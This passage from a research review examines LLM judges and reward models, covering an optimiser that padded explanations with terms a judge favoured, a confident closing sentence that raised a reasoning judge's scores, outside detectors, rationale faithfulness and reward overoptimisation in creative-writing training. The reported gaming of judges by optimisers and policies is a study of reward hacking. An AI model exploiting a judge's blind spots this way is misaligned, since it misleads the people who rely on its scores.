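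The system reviewed contract clauses for violations of company policy. For each clause, a human reviewer had recorded whether it violated the policy, which words were at fault and why. A language model judged whether the system's explanation meant the same as the reviewer's. Another model, the optimiser, repeatedly rewrote the system's prompt to raise the score. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms, so the optimiser, which had not been told about this preference, made the system begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them.

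The judge could also reject a sound explanation for lacking the expected words. In one case, the reviewer and the system both flagged a revenue target in a services agreement. The reviewer wrote that the target belonged in a different type of contract, and the system wrote that the contractor did not control revenue. The judge failed the system's explanation because it lacked a standard phrase.

Wahi does not give the precision figures or print the added passage, and the measurements are single runs on small sets. The sets of policy cases had at most 19 clauses each. At that size, 23.1% fits 3 cases out of 13, and 80.0% fits 8 out of 10 or 12 out of 15, so the two rates must cover different numbers of cases unless Wahi pooled several sets. The incident shows that this kind of gaming can happen, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is.

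Testing the new prompt on fresh clauses with the same judge would not have exposed the trick, because the fixed passage works for any clause. Wahi points out that, in general, testing on new inputs can reveal memorised cases but miss a shortcut that works on the judge for any input. Here, the separate measure of defects revealed the problem.

Stock phrases should be less likely to earn credit from the Qwen team's meta-judge. It is instructed to compare meanings and reject vague statements, and each reason counts only once. However, it is given only the two lists of reasons and not the answers, so it cannot check whether an unmatched reason is false. Average precision also penalises false reasons only lightly. If the experts list four faults, a judge that gives two of them and nothing else scores (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. A judge that gives all four, each preceded by a false claim, scores (1/2 + 2/4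 + 3/6 + 4/8)/4, which is also 0.5. False claims at the end of the list do not lower the score.

Wang and colleagues fixed the number of reasons in testing, which would limit padding, but not in training. They do not report that their judges padded their lists, as the judges in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* did. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* tried to discourage repeated criticisms by telling the matching model to check for them first.

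The final judge in that study used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for a verdict-only judge. It wrote "unusable" and "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. The researchers interpret this as more precise criticism, but it could also come partly from copying the annotators' style, and word counts cannot separate the two.

### What human reasons leave out

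One of the Qwen team's examples shows how a list of human reasons can omit a valid point. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. Answer A suggests that the user means Geoffrey Howe, who may have called himself "mesmerised". Answer B says that no source supports the claim. One annotator noted that Hurd's first name was Douglas, and a minister called Douglas Hurd served under Thatcher. When GPT-5 turned the comments into a list, it discarded this remark as irrelevant.

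GPT-5 later judged the same comparison and criticised A for overlooking Douglas Hurd. This was the second of its four reasons, and the other three matched the complete human list. Its rationale consistency was 100%, because that measure ignores extra reasons. The training reward would have been (1 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.81, or 1 if it had left Hurd out. Training with this reward can therefore discourage a judge from listing a true observation early if the human list lacks it.

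The lists also record only faults, so if an expert preferred an answer for its warmth, that reason appears only if someone also described the other answer as cold. This matters less for code, where experts can point to a bug, than for advice or fiction.

Human explanations may also be poor evidence of why people chose as they did. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested 50 people for choice blindness, in which someone fails to notice that their choice has been switched and defends the option they rejected. Participants chose the better of two AI answers, and the researchers switched the choice in 200 trials. The study found choice blindness in this task too, but some participants who did not report the switch still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so their explanations kept some trace of it.

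Human choices can themselves be unstable. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority's view of whether something was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts. Those were value judgments, on which people may have no settled opinion. An expert's report that a product name is missing is easier to trust, because anyone can check it.

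In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a judge rewarded for its reasons on examples with human comments, and for its verdict alone on the rest, did worse than one rewarded only for its verdicts throughout. The researchers attribute this to conflicting signals, which they avoided by using their meta-judge to score the reasons where human comments were missing. They also warn that reasons from HelpSteer3 may not suit groups with different preferences.

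A judge's reasons can become more like human reasons even if the judge isn't trained on human reasons. Sun and colleagues' method raised average precision from 0.21 to 0.26 on the Qwen team's HelpSteer3 benchmark.

Even when a judge's reasons match human reasons, they may not be faithful, or even depend on the answers it is judging. To test for this dependence, Sun and colleagues edited one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important fault. Their Llama-based judge updated its assessment of that fault in 88.9% of cases, compared with 64.5% for the model they started from. It repeated a claim that the edit had made false in 11.1% of cases, compared with 34.0% for the starting model.

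## A judge asked to detect its own manipulation

Checking a judge's reasons takes human comments, reference rationales or a second model. It would be easier to ask the judge itself whether an answer is trying to manipulate it. *Thinking Reward Models Have a Self-Blind Spot*, a 2026 conference paper, tested this with a judge that scored answers higher when they included one extra sentence. Asking the judge did not help, but a small separate model detected the sentence easily.

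### One confident sentence

The researchers trained three reward models on the same data from UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers with written critiques. The three were a scalar model, a judge that gave only a score, and a judge that worked through several criteria in writing before scoring. They then made six kinds of superficial change to a policy's answers and scored each version with all three models.

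Five of the changes lowered the scores from all three models. The sixth, a confident closing sentence, raised only the reasoning judge's score, by 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.30). The scalar model's score did not change.

The effect is small, since a gain of 0.20 standard deviations would move an average answer to about the 58th percentile. The researchers tested six changes on three models, but even with 18 comparisons, an interval this far from zero would be unlikely to arise by chance. A small bonus can still matter under GRPO, and a closing sentence is easy to add to any answer. However, the researchers did not train a policy against the judge, so we don't know whether a policy would learn to add the sentence or how much it could raise its reward by doing so.

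### Asking the judge

The researchers next asked the reasoning judge explicitly whether the answer was gaming it. Scores rose by 0.21 points for genuine answers and 0.25 for manipulated ones, whereas a useful check would have lowered only the manipulated answers' scores. A manipulated answer rose from 8.54 to 8.79, which ranked it above the genuine one.

Most of this increase was unrelated to manipulation, since genuine answers gained almost as much. Perhaps the judge classified the answers as honest and scored them higher for it. The extra 0.04 points for manipulated answers is too small to show much by itself. More importantly, the question did not reduce the advantage of the added sentence.

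*Reasoning Models Can be Easily Hacked by Fake Reasoning Bias* also found that self-reflection has limited value. It tested judges with misleading cues, including fake chains of reasoning. Reasoning models resisted the cues better than ordinary models on factual tasks but worse on subjective ones. A prompt warning the judge about such cues improved accuracy by up to 12% on factual tasks but by only 1–3% on subjective ones. Asking the judge to reflect on its verdict helped about as much.

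Asking the judge a separate question may work better. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested judges that decide whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it, conflicts or is insufficient. On 150 claims labelled as having conflicting evidence, four judges wrongly chose one side between 21% and 48% of the time. Xu then asked the judges, in a fresh context, whether the evidence was two-sided. Two of them recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the cases they had got wrong. These two could evidently detect a conflict that had not affected their verdicts. But Xu asked about the evidence, not about manipulation, and nobody had written the evidence to fool a judge.

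### A classifier outside the judge

To test whether the added sentence was hard to detect, the self-blind-spot study fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, as a classifier on about 1,400 examples. The study compared this classifier with a detector that treated a low score from the reasoning judge as a sign of manipulation.

They measured both detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random genuine one, with ties counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. They also measured how many manipulated answers each detector caught when allowed to wrongly flag 10% of genuine ones.

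| Detector | AUROC | Manipulated answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 3B classifier | 0.973 | 94.6% |
| Reasoning judge's score | 0.420 | 0.5% |

The judge's score detects manipulation worse than guessing because manipulation raises the score. This result mostly repeats the first experiment. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 0.20 standard deviations gives an AUROC of about 0.44, close to the reported 0.420. Treating high scores as suspicious would raise the AUROC to only 0.58, because many genuine answers also score well.

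The comparison also favours the classifier, which was trained on labelled examples of the manipulation, while the judge was trained to measure quality. Fine-tuning the judge on the same 1,400 examples would be a fairer test. The classifier's success shows that the manipulation leaves an obvious trace in the text, and the judge might learn to detect it just as well.

Even this classifier would produce many false alarms if manipulation were rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers contain the sentence. At the setting in the table, the classifier catches about 95 of them and wrongly flags 990 genuine answers, so only 9% of its alarms are correct. If half of the answers contain the sentence, 90% of its alarms are correct. The classifier would therefore be more useful for noticing that a policy has adopted a trick than for judging individual answers early in training.

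A developer could instead subtract reward from every answer the classifier flags, but the policy would then be training against the classifier too. The test covered only one kind of manipulation, and a classifier that has learned to recognise confident closing sentences may miss a confident opening. The classifier's AUROC, like a judge's static accuracy, was measured on a fixed set of answers.

### Other outside checks

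A program can do part of the checking when an answer contains a definite value. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had a judge extract the value from each response and a program verify it. The researchers tested the system on 1,000 abnormal responses, including irrelevant answers, plausible wrong answers and deliberate attacks. Without the program, the judge was about as accurate on ordinary responses (95.3%), but it accepted more of the responses that gave no final answer (15.1%). The program cannot correct a bad extraction, however. When the judge could see the correct value, it sometimes copied that instead of the one in the response.

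For essays and advice, the outside checker usually has to be another language model, which also makes errors. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step, then replaced one step of each with a plausible but illogical one. Three models detected the fault 83–95% of the time when shown the altered step and those before it, but they also rejected 10–30% of the original, correct steps. When they had to search a whole solution for a fault, they reported a fault in 40–55% of the correct solutions.

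The models were even worse at noticing omissions. Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, and the models still gave the remaining reasoning about 3 out of 4 for completeness. Sun and colleagues' rationale scorer also found missing reasons harder to detect than invented evidence or a reversed verdict. Such a checker may therefore pass a rationale that never mentions the problem with an answer.

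A third option is to ignore the judge's verdict and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained small classifiers called probes to predict human preferences from the activations of 50 judges. They used LLMBar, a benchmark with an adversarial part in which the worse answer is made to look better. The probes matched the human labels 84.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for the judges' verdicts.

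Part of the probes' success came from length, because choosing the shorter answer would have matched 79.9% of the labels. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still matched 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. So the judges' activations contained information about quality that their verdicts did not reflect. But the probes had no advantage on two tasks where a judge scored one answer at a time against a list of criteria, a setup closer to the one in the self-blind-spot study.

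### Was the rationale written after the fact?

The self-blind-spot researchers suggest that the judge's written criteria rationalise the score after the fact rather than determine it. This would explain why the reasoning did not protect the judge, but it does not easily explain why only the reasoning judge was affected.

The confident sentence raised the score from the reasoning judge but not from the answer-only judge. If the rationale had no influence on the score, we would expect the two judges to behave similarly, since both learned from the same critiques. The difference suggests that the sentence changes what the reasoning judge writes, which then changes the score. For example, the judge might write that the answer reaches a clear and authoritative conclusion and give it credit for that. The rationale would then be faithful but unsound, as it probably was when Meta's gold judge accepted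 an invented usage policy.

The researchers could still be right. The two judges are separately trained models, and learning to write critiques may have made one of them more sensitive to tone even if its critiques don't affect its score. The failed self-check fits both explanations too, because a judge can miss a manipulation whether or not its reasons affect its score. Distinguishing the two explanations requires an experiment that changes the rationale but keeps the answer the same.

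### Evidence from judges

In the summarisation tests of *Faithful or Fabricated?*, reasoning also increased the effect of a confident tone. The researchers rewrote one of two summaries to sound more assertive without changing its facts, and showed the pair to five small open models. When the models gave a verdict with a brief explanation, the confident summary's share of verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. When the prompt told them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, it rose by 8 to 14 points.

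A third procedure almost eliminated the effect. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries using only those notes, which it could not change. The share rose by at most 2 points. The study reports no confidence intervals, and these judges often called a tie, which leaves fewer verdicts for tone to change. Even so, the results suggest that the effect of a rationale depends on how the judge must write it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found similar variation among models that weighed sources. Turning on reasoning roughly doubled the influence of a source's presentation on a Qwen model, increased it slightly for Claude Sonnet and Opus, and reduced it slightly for Claude Haiku.

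Checking whether a judge's rationale mentions a cue is a poor way to tell whether the cue affected its choice. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, swapping the dates attached to two stories changed how often Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, but the model's rationales never mentioned the dates. When judging factual answers, Qwen3-235B mentioned the authors' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, although swapping those labels changed its choices by only 3 points. The study's prompt asked for the choice before the reason, so the results are weak evidence about judges that reason first.

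*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It studied a diffusion model that checks factual claims. Such a model can fill in the words of its output in any order, so the researchers could fix one part and let it write the rest. When they fixed a wrong verdict, the model wrote a justification for the right one in 44% of cases. When they fixed the justification instead, the verdict depended strongly on the quality of the reasoning. The model normally settled on a verdict within its first few steps, but an early decision does not prove that the reasons have no effect, because the verdict may still change if the reasons change. Most judges write from left to right, so they may behave differently.

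### Evidence from models solving problems

Much of the cited research on unfaithful reasoning tested models answering questions, not judging answers. The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", which planted hints in the questions. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the models mentioned the hints in only 25–39% of the cases where they had demonstrably used them.

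*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what such tests show, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. A rationale may describe real steps but leave out one influence, and a model may repeat a hint and then reject it. Measuring mentions is also error-prone. When the researchers used one language model to detect whether reasoning credited the hint, its judgments matched people's 80% of the time.

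Other studies alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models. Removing a step changed the answers of general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4, less than 18% of the time. It changed the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. The effect can also depend on which part of the reasoning a researcher alters. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that a model solving mathematics problems often revised its guesses up to a certain point, after which the remaining steps seemed to have no effect on the answer.

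In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted a flawed argument at the start of 12 open models' reasoning. They counted a model as faithful on a problem if the argument influenced its later reasoning or answer and the model explained every change of position. By this standard, 49.7% of the results were unfaithful.

In most failures, the model changed position without identifying the flaw in the inserted argument, which can happen when it silently corrects the error. The figure therefore does not mean that half of the reasoning had no effect. A judge that silently corrected a false reason would reach a better verdict but give a misleading rationale.

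Han and colleagues also found that adding reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Verdict-only training uses a similar reward, so it might have the same effect on judges, but these models were solving problems and classifying texts. In the task most like judging, deciding whether a research paper was acceptable, 58% of results were faithful, compared with 28% in mathematics. The 58% figure excludes more than half of the paper reviews, mostly because the model already agreed with the inserted argument.

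### A direct test

A researcher could test the reasoning judge by exchanging its rationales. Let y be an ordinary answer and y′ the same answer with the confident closing sentence. The judge writes a rationale z for y and a rationale z′ for y′. The researcher then has the judge score each answer after each rationale, as if it had just written that rationale itself. If S(y, z) is the average score for answer y after rationale z, then:

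effect through the rationale = S(y, z′) − S(y, z)

direct effect of the sentence = S(y′, z) − S(y, z)

The table uses invented scores to show what each explanation predicts if the sentence adds 0.20 points in total.

| Answer | Rationale written for | Score if the rationale matters | Score if it is written after the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary answer | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Ordinary | Manipulated answer | 8.20 | 8.00 |
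| Manipulated | Ordinary answer | 8.00 | 8.20 |
| Manipulated | Manipulated answer | 8.20 | 8.20 |

A real result would probably fall between the two. The exchange would need many rationales for each answer, because a judge's reasons vary between attempts. Exchanging two rationales written for the same ordinary answer would show how much the score changes by chance. The researcher would also have to remove any provisional score from the rationales, since the judge could copy it. Rationales that quote the closing sentence would need separate handling, because the quotation would look out of place beside the ordinary answer.

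A second test would edit one reason at a time. The researcher could replace "the conclusion is clear and authoritative" with "the conclusion adds nothing", keeping the length similar, and check whether the score falls. Reversing an important reason, such as a claim that a calculation is correct, would show whether the judge responds to its rationale at all. If the score stays the same, the researcher should let the judge continue writing and see whether it corrects the edit, because it may have noticed the false statement rather than ignored the rationale.

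Replacing a reason is a better test of whether the model relies on it than deleting it. *CRoS* (2026) points out that cutting reasoning short also removes information, so the answer may change only because the model had less to work with. The problem gets worse if developers use such a test as a training reward. Models rewarded for changing their answers when their reasoning was cut short learned to write less informative reasoning. Only 27–30% of it explicitly derived the final answer, compared with 74% under *CRoS*'s own method, which scrambles the reasoning instead.

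A developer could use the result to decide where to intervene. If the closing sentence raises the score by changing the judge's rationale, training the judge to give better reasons could reduce the sentence's effect. If it changes the score directly, a meta-judge could approve every rationale while the policy continued to earn the bonus. The developer would also need to repeat the test on answers from a policy trained against the judge, because that policy might find another sentence that affects the score differently.

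## Judges that reason and judges that only answer, compared in creative writing

The self-blind-spot study compared a reasoning judge with an answer-only one on fixed answers, without training a policy against either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, published in October 2026, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov used both kinds of judge to train policies to write short stories. The reasoning judges predicted the gold judge's verdicts on a fixed set of stories better, but in most settings the gold judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with answer-only judges. Meta's experiments had produced the opposite ranking.

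### From Reddit votes to a gold judge

The labels come from votes on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as better. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the winner was posted later. They also required at least 10 votes for each story and a clear gap between their vote counts. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length gave no advantage.

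Raychev and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to name the better story without giving reasons. This gold judge agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled about 21,800 other pairs to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the gold judge's choices. The reasoning judges had verdict-only training, using GRPO with a reward for the correct verdict.

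The reward also included a bonus meant to reduce position bias. The bonus doubled the reward for correct verdicts if most of the judge's attempts were right in both orders. It had almost no effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the doubling.

The researchers chose GRPO after comparing several training methods on the 4-billion-parameter judge. Without training, this judge matched 60.0% of the gold judge's verdicts. Training on its own successful rationales raised this to 60.7%, imitating Qwen3-32B's reasoning raised it to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. With GRPO, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size.

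Fein and colleagues found that reasoning made judges worse at predicting the votes. Their judges matched about 78% of votes when they only answered and 72% when they were trained to imitate rationales written by GPT-4.1. Imitation also worked poorly for Raychev and colleagues, so the lower accuracy in the earlier study may be due more to the training method than to reasoning.

### Online DPO and Elo ratings

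The policies were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and trained with online DPO instead of GRPO. Ordinary, or offline, DPO uses pairs of answers collected before training starts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, drew the pairs from the policy during training. At each step, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, a language model picks the better one, and DPO updates the policy on that choice. People who compared summaries from the two methods preferred the online policy's 64% of the time and the offline policy's 8% of the time, with ties making up the rest.

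For a preferred story y⁺ and a rejected story y⁻, DPO calculates a margin m and a loss, which training tries to reduce:

m = log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

loss = −log[1/(1 + e^(−βm))]

Here π is the probability of a story under the policy, and π_ref is its probability under a frozen reference model. The margin m grows as the policy shifts probability from the rejected story to the preferred one. Like the coefficient of a KL penalty, β limits how far the policy moves from the reference. The loss falls to about 0.1 when βm reaches 2.2, which takes a margin of 22 nats if β is 0.1 but 1,100 nats if β is 0.002. Training therefore keeps widening the margin for much longer when β is small.

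The judge compared each pair in both orders, and the training program discarded pairs where the two verdicts cancelled out. Every 10 steps, for about 460 steps, the researchers saved the policy's stories for a fixed set of prompts. The gold judge compared stories from different policies and stages of training, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A policy with a lead of D points should win this share of comparisons:

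share of wins = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal ratings mean an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 400 means 91%. Ratings are comparable only if they were fitted to the same set of comparisons.

### Higher accuracy, lower peaks

The table shows how much higher the peak gold rating was for the policy trained with an answer-only judge than for the policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size.

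| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The answer-only judge produced the higher peak in seven of the eight settings. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Averaging each policy's five best ratings, which reduces the influence of a single lucky rating, gives a lead of 107 points.

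Five of the intervals lie entirely above zero, but they reflect only the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons. The researchers trained one policy with each judge in each setting, so the intervals don't include the random variation between training runs. Four of the eight settings also use 4-billion-parameter judges. If the same two judges were used in all four, a peculiarity of either would affect half of the results.

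Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling 130 points on average from peak to end, compared with 60 for those trained with answer-only judges. In a separate set of ratings, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at 803 with the gold judge at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. At those ratings, the gold judge would prefer the later stories to the earlier ones only about 15% of the time. Over the same period, the policy's rating from the judge that trained it rose from 1,808 to 1,972.

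By then, a policy trained with the original, untrained version of this reasoning judge had a slightly higher gold rating, 542. Ten steps earlier it had been well behind, at 414 to 577, so the order at any one step means little. Training the judge had raised its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, but by the end of the run this had given the policy trained with it no clear advantage.

Raychev and colleagues suggest that verdict-only training may have taught the reasoning judges to produce rationales that supported the right labels on human stories but became unreliable on the policy's stories. This would fit the earlier evidence on spurious correctness, but they did not assess the rationales, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

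### Stopping the judge's training early

They also tested whether the most accurate version of a judge is the best one for training a policy. They saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge every 50 steps during its training and trained a policy with each saved version.

| Judge's training steps | Static accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.7% |
| 50 | 61.5% |
| 100 | 64.5% |
| 150 | 68.7% |
| 200 | 71.5% |
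| 250 | 79.2% |
| 300 | 82.3% |

The judge from step 250 produced a better policy than the more accurate judge from step 300. This is one comparison between two versions of one judge, and the study does not report how much better the policy was.

In an earlier study, *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions, using scalar reward models saved at different stages of training. Moderately accurate reward models produced better policies than the most accurate ones, which they suspected led to overfitting. But the final scores came from other reward models that were only 70 to 78% accurate themselves.

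The DPO loss helps explain how a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. When a judge picks the wrong story, the update shifts the margin for that pair towards that story, and the effect on the policy depends on how the two stories differ. Suppose one judge makes 21 mistakes in 100 pairs for unrelated reasons, while another makes 18, always by choosing the story with a sentimental ending. The first judge's mistakes push the policy in different directions and partly cancel out, while the second's all push it towards sentimental endings. As the policy writes more of these endings, the second judge makes more mistakes, and its accuracy on human stories would not reveal the increase.

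The judge's accuracy also does not show which pairs it removes from training. A judge removes a pair if its verdict changes when the stories swap places, so two equally accurate judges can train a policy on different pairs. The researchers did not keep the data needed to measure either effect.

A developer who chooses a version of the judge by the policies it produces has to train several policies and have a trustworthy way to compare them. Here the gold judge compared them, so step 250 was the best stopping point only by that judge's standard.

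### Larger judges and larger policies

The following table gives the average of each policy's five best gold ratings for some of the larger settings.

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 4B | 1,467 | 1,326 |
| 4B | 8B | 1,513 | 1,488 |
| 4B | 14B | 1,630 | 1,437 |
| 8B | 4B | 1,645 | 1,402 |

With a 4-billion-parameter policy, larger answer-only judges kept producing better results, even when they were much larger than the policy. Larger reasoning judges also tended to produce better results, but less consistently, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

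The table also compares two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between policy and judge. The larger policy with the smaller judge did better than the reverse when judges only answered (1,645 to 1,513), but worse when they reasoned (1,402 to 1,488). These scores don't show which combination takes the least compute, because a reasoning judge writes far more text for each verdict.

Raychev and colleagues fitted a line to all 16 policies. With answer-only judges, each doubling of policy size went with a gain of 176 points, and each doubling of judge size with a gain of 136. With reasoning judges, the gains were 119 and 116 points respectively. The fit uses six coefficients for 16 results, so it summarises these runs and may not predict others.

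Larger policies peaked sooner when they trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. This may be because a more capable policy finds the judge's weaknesses faster. Gao and colleagues did not see this effect of policy size with scalar reward models. The largest policy also had a higher peak than the smaller ones, so a developer who stopped training at the right time would still have preferred it.

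### Weaker regularisation and higher gold scores

In another experiment, Raychev and colleagues varied β and used an answer-only judge to supply the preferences. The lowest β produced the highest gold ratings, although a low β might be expected to let the policy exploit its judge and lose gold score. The gold rating peaked at 357 with β at 0.1 and at 1,122 with β at 0.002. The three values in between did not follow a strict order, as 0.02 scored slightly higher than 0.01.

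An earlier study of offline DPO, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that loosening the constraint on divergence from the reference model first raised and then lowered GPT-4's ratings of the policies' summaries. The study covered policies with up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarise Reddit posts using seven values of β. Policies with a weak constraint often did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

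Fresh pairs may account for part of the difference. Offline DPO keeps training the policy on texts it may no longer write, while online DPO uses judgments of its current outputs. In Guo and colleagues' summarisation test, the offline policy's win rate dropped sharply around step 3,500, but the online policy's kept rising.

The writing runs may also have been too short to reach a decline. The sweep over β lasted only 260 steps, and by then the policy with β at 0.1 had hardly moved from the reference. Its recorded KL divergence was about 0.06, compared with about 0.89 for the policy with β at 0.002, although the researchers had smoothed these figures and do not treat them as exact. All five policies could have been on the rising part of the curve, where moving further from the reference helps.

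The sweep used only an answer-only judge, so it cannot show whether a higher β would have prevented the larger declines after training with reasoning judges.

### Doubts about the gold ratings

All of these results depend on a gold judge that learned from votes on human stories. Votes can reflect social motives as well as quality, and Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. They also trained a scalar reward model on their data and compared its rankings with new readers' preferences. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 people compared the story the model ranked highest with the one it ranked lowest. The readers chose the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41% of the time. The model had agreed with 78% of the votes on human stories, about as many as the gold judge did, but it was a much weaker guide to readers'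 preferences among these machine-written stories, even though they did not come from policies trained against it.

Raychev and colleagues checked their result with a second judge, Qwen3-235B. They used 4-billion-parameter policies trained with either 4- or 14-billion-parameter judges, and took the snapshot of each policy that the gold judge rated best. Qwen3-235B compared 40 pairs of stories for each training judge size. It preferred the answer-only policy's story in 17 pairs with the 4-billion-parameter judges and 25 with the 14-billion-parameter judges, or 42 of 80 overall (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42 to 63%).

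The researchers call this inconclusive, and it does not show which policies are better, but it suggests that the second judge did not share the gold judge's strong preference. The leads under the gold judge in these two settings, 135 and 269 Elo points, correspond to winning about 27 and 33 comparisons out of 40, or 60 out of 80 in total. That is 75%, well outside the interval. This prediction is rough because Elo ratings come from comparisons with many opponents. The second judge also used different criteria and saw each pair in only one order. It was another answer-only Qwen3 model, so a judge from a different family might have disagreed with the gold judge even more.

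Repetition in the stories raises another doubt. At its peak, the 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. The policy trained with the reasoning judge also settled into a recognisable style, but repeated lines less often.

The gold judge compared stories for one prompt at a time, so it could not detect that the openings were the same across prompts. A reader might like the opening in one story but would probably find the policy unimaginative after reading twenty. The researchers do not print the line, so we cannot tell whether the judge overrated it or whether it was a good opening that the policy overused. Either way, the highest gold rating did not mean the most varied writing. Fein and colleagues had read 50 pairs from their data and found that the winning stories often contained an unexpected twist or surprising humour.

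### Why Meta found the opposite

In Meta's study, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning judges led to much higher gold scores than non-reasoning ones, although at least one policy earned its score with invented rules. Their findings and those of Raychev and colleagues disagree less than their headline results suggest, because Meta's successful judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges with GRPO alone, as Raychev and colleagues did, the policies trained against those judges overoptimised.

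| | Meta | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Gold judge | Reasons at length | Only answers |
| Policies trained with answer-only judges | Gold score collapsed | Usually the higher peak |
| Policies trained with GRPO-only reasoning judges | Gold score collapsed | Usually a lower peak and a larger decline |
| Policies trained with judges that imitated the gold judge's reasoning | Gold score kept rising | Not possible, since the gold judge wrote none |

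Results still differ for answer-only judges, which did badly at Meta but well in creative writing. Comparing pairs instead of giving scores does not seem to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also trained judges to compare pairs, and their reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the answer-only judge. Training with the reasoning judge again led to better results under the gold judge.

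In both studies, the best judge was the one whose way of reaching a verdict was closest to the gold judge's. Meta's gold judge reasoned, and the best training judges had copied its reasoning. In the creative writing study, the gold judge and the answer-only judges were all Qwen3 models that had learned to answer directly by imitating labels. A policy could therefore keep its gold rating here by exploiting mistakes that its judge shares with the gold judge, which is also the less favourable explanation of Meta's results.

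This explanation is an inference from comparing the two studies, and neither tested it. The answer-only judges would have to resemble the gold judge on stories written by the trained policies, because on ordinary stories the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often. Raychev and colleagues raise the related possibility that fine-tuned judges fall back on the preferences of their original models on unfamiliar text. If the gold judge and the answer-only judges share those preferences, part of the measured advantage may not reflect better writing.

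*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) offers indirect support. The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 both to write training answers for smaller models and to judge the results. For each pair of judges, it compared the win rate a judge gave its own student with the average of the two judges' rates for that student. For Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini on Arena-Hard, the judges' rates for their own students exceeded this average by a mean of 28.7% of its value, about what we would see if each judge gave its own student a win rate of 64% and the other judge gave that student 36%. There was almost no such bias between GPT-4o and Llama. The students also learned by imitating answers, whereas the policies in the creative writing study learned from verdicts.

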